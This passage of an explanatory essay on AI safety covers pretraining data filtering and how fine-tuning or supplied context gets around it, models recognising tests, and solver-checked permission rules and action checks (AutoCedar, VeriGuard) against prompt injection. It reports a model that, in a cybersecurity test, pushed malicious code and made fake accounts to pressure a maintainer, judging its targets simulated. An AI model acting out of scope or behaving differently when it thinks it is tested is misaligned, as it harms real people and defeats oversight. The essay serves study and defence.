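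The main advantage was durability. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and a few hundred training steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect even when the further training used harmless text from Wikipedia, while the filtered models gained none of the filtered-out knowledge. This resembles the difference between a shielded policy, whose protection lasts only while the shield stays in place, and a bare policy that has become safer.

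However, filtering doesn't help when somebody supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a scientific abstract with the answer, so a model with a search tool could get around the filter. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection. But no combination withstood an attacker who retrained the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology but found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering alone.

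The paper suggests that filtering worked here but not in the earlier test because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so removing those documents leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. A tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts, so a model can pick it up from many sources or from a few examples in a prompt. The two experiments fit this hypothesis, but they used different attacks and models of different sizes, both small by current standards.

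In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that filtering for open-weight protein models was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Protein models learn from different data, so this doesn't contradict the result for language models, but it shows that the durability may not extend to other kinds of model.

Developers can combine early and late methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered personal information and sexual content out of the pretraining data. After pretraining, they trained one copy of the model for ability and another for safety, then used both to train the final model.

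### When a model recognises a test

Most of these results come from behavioural tests, which rely on a model behaving the same way in use as in the test. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, as AISI warned in April 2026, so good results are weaker evidence of safety.

AISI (2026) investigated a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the scenario in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations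 where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason was better training or awareness of the test.

Moving safety into pretraining leaves this problem in place, because researchers use the same kinds of test to check whether it worked. A rule enforced outside the model avoids the problem because it applies whether or not the model thinks it is being tested.

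### Permission rules checked by a solver

An agent's action usually reaches other software as a structured request, such as "user A wants to download file B". Engineers can build something much like a shield by defining exactly which requests to allow and using a solver to check that definition for every possible request.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use language models to write such rules in Cedar, a language for permissions. One of their examples is a musician who shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. AutoCedar proceeds as follows:

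1. A language model expresses each requirement as a small condition, such as "the track is not under embargo".
2. A reviewer, either a person or another language model, approves or rejects each condition.
3. A program combines the approved conditions into a set L of requests that the rules must allow and a set U of requests that they may allow.
4. A language model writes the full rules, and a solver checks that the set P of requests they allow satisfies L ⊆ P ⊆ U.
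5. If the check fails, the solver returns a counterexample where there is one, and the program tells the language model whether to tighten or loosen the rules.

When Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule by hand, the solver found a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the program flagged the rules as too permissive.

On 221 tasks that came with a finished target, AutoCedar always produced rules that passed. With GPT-5.5, it needed fewer than two attempts per task on average and cost about four cents. Feedback improved the results in a comparison on 100 tasks. The model succeeded on 85 when it wrote the rules once from the description, on 94 when it could revise them using the solver's raw output, and on all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions.

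A harder test is whether the rules match what the requirements mean. Vatsa and colleagues independently compiled 200 sets of reference rules and had a language model describe each set in ordinary prose. AutoCedar's rules allowed exactly the same requests as the reference rules in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote the rules directly. On 316 requests based on real requirements documents, AutoCedar's rules gave the right decision for 268 and the directly written rules for 109, counting requests that the generated rules could not express as failures.

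In the reference test, 197 sets of rules passed every check, but 19 of them were wrong. All 19 errors came from the target in step 3. In 17 of these cases, the target required the rules to allow something that the reference forbids, so about 9% of the proved rule sets gave somebody access they shouldn't have had. Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining together the conditions behind L always gives rules that pass a target AutoCedar has calculated. Building the rules this way, instead of checking them afterwards, would therefore have produced the same 19 errors, because the mistake was already in the specification.

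AutoCedar also doesn't check rules that allow actions that never appear in the requirements. If the reviewer accepts a vocabulary in which "band member" means a member of any band, no later check can catch the mistake. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the system with human reviewers, who might find more of these errors or approve them out of habit. Their reference descriptions were more explicit than real requirements documents, which probably made the task easier.

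### Checking an agent's actions

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea directly to agents. A language model takes a request such as "the agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses" and writes a short Python function that allows or denies an action, along with formal conditions that the function must satisfy. The system then resolves ambiguities, runs tests and uses a program verifier to prove that the function meets the conditions. The function checks each action the agent proposes before the agent takes it.

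Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard with four language models against attacks such as malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. Without a defence, about 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded on average, depending on the language model, while none succeeded with VeriGuard. A much simpler defence, which used a language model to check whether each action broke the rules, also stopped every attack. But agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard (57% to 85%) than with the simpler defence (40% to 68%).

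The proof probably doesn't explain this advantage. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added formal verification. The way VeriGuard intervened mattered more. In tests with one language model, agents completed 45% of their tasks when VeriGuard blocked only the offending tool call. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised this to 62%, but 12% of attacks succeeded. Combining the two methods stopped all attacks, and agents completed 63% of their tasks. The benchmark provides no evidence that the proof improved security, although the proof might catch rare errors that the benchmark doesn't contain.

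The proof also doesn't cover two steps. A language model writes the formal conditions, so somebody has to check that they match the original request. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the soundness of the verification depends on this check. During use, a language model also reads the agent's data and extracts the values the function needs. If it overlooks one outside address in a list of recipients, the verified function approves the email.

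Both systems decide on one action at a time, which creates the same difficulty as checking a cart's moves separately. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to email a business partner, but doing both can leak the file. To prevent this, the rules must take earlier actions into account, for example by forbidding outside emails once the agent has opened a confidential file.

### When proofs become cheap

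Permission rules protect people only if the software that enforces them works. Language models can now write proofs about software, as they did for the compression program lean-zip. But such a proof may fall well short of showing that the program is correct. For example, it might show only that the program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Larger inputs might still cause memory errors, and the program could still compute the wrong answer on the inputs the proof covers.

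In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expects people to use AI-written code differently once proofs are easy to produce. He would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review the code. He argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because a small, trustworthy checker will reject it and the model can try again.

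However, a proof checker can't detect when a valid proof establishes the wrong theorem. The company Succinct had Claude verify the mathematics in its paper on VEIL. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that this took one to two times as long as writing the VEIL paper and revealed a real bug. But a mistake in the trusted base, the part of a proof that people have to take as given, weakened one of the theorems, though Claude had proved the stronger version anyway. The team found most of the problems it describes only after building a tool to audit the proofs.

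Making proofs faster to produce helps both approaches, but it weakens Hall's main argument for construction, which is that it saves effort. In a hypothetical example, a specification takes three days to write and review. The proof takes another 20 days for an existing program, or 10 for a program built to be provable. If AI makes the proof work 100 times faster, the totals fall from 23 and 13 days to 3.2 and 3.1. Construction then saves 0.1 days instead of 10, and nearly all the remaining work is writing and reviewing the specification.

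Existing software gains the most from this change because its developers usually didn't plan for a proof. For new software, an AI system can write the code and proof together and change the code whenever the proof fails, so building safety in takes less work too. Tools for verifying transformers aren't ready to produce such proofs about the language model itself. For now, the proofs cover the software around an agent, and the safety of the agent's own choices depends on training and tests.
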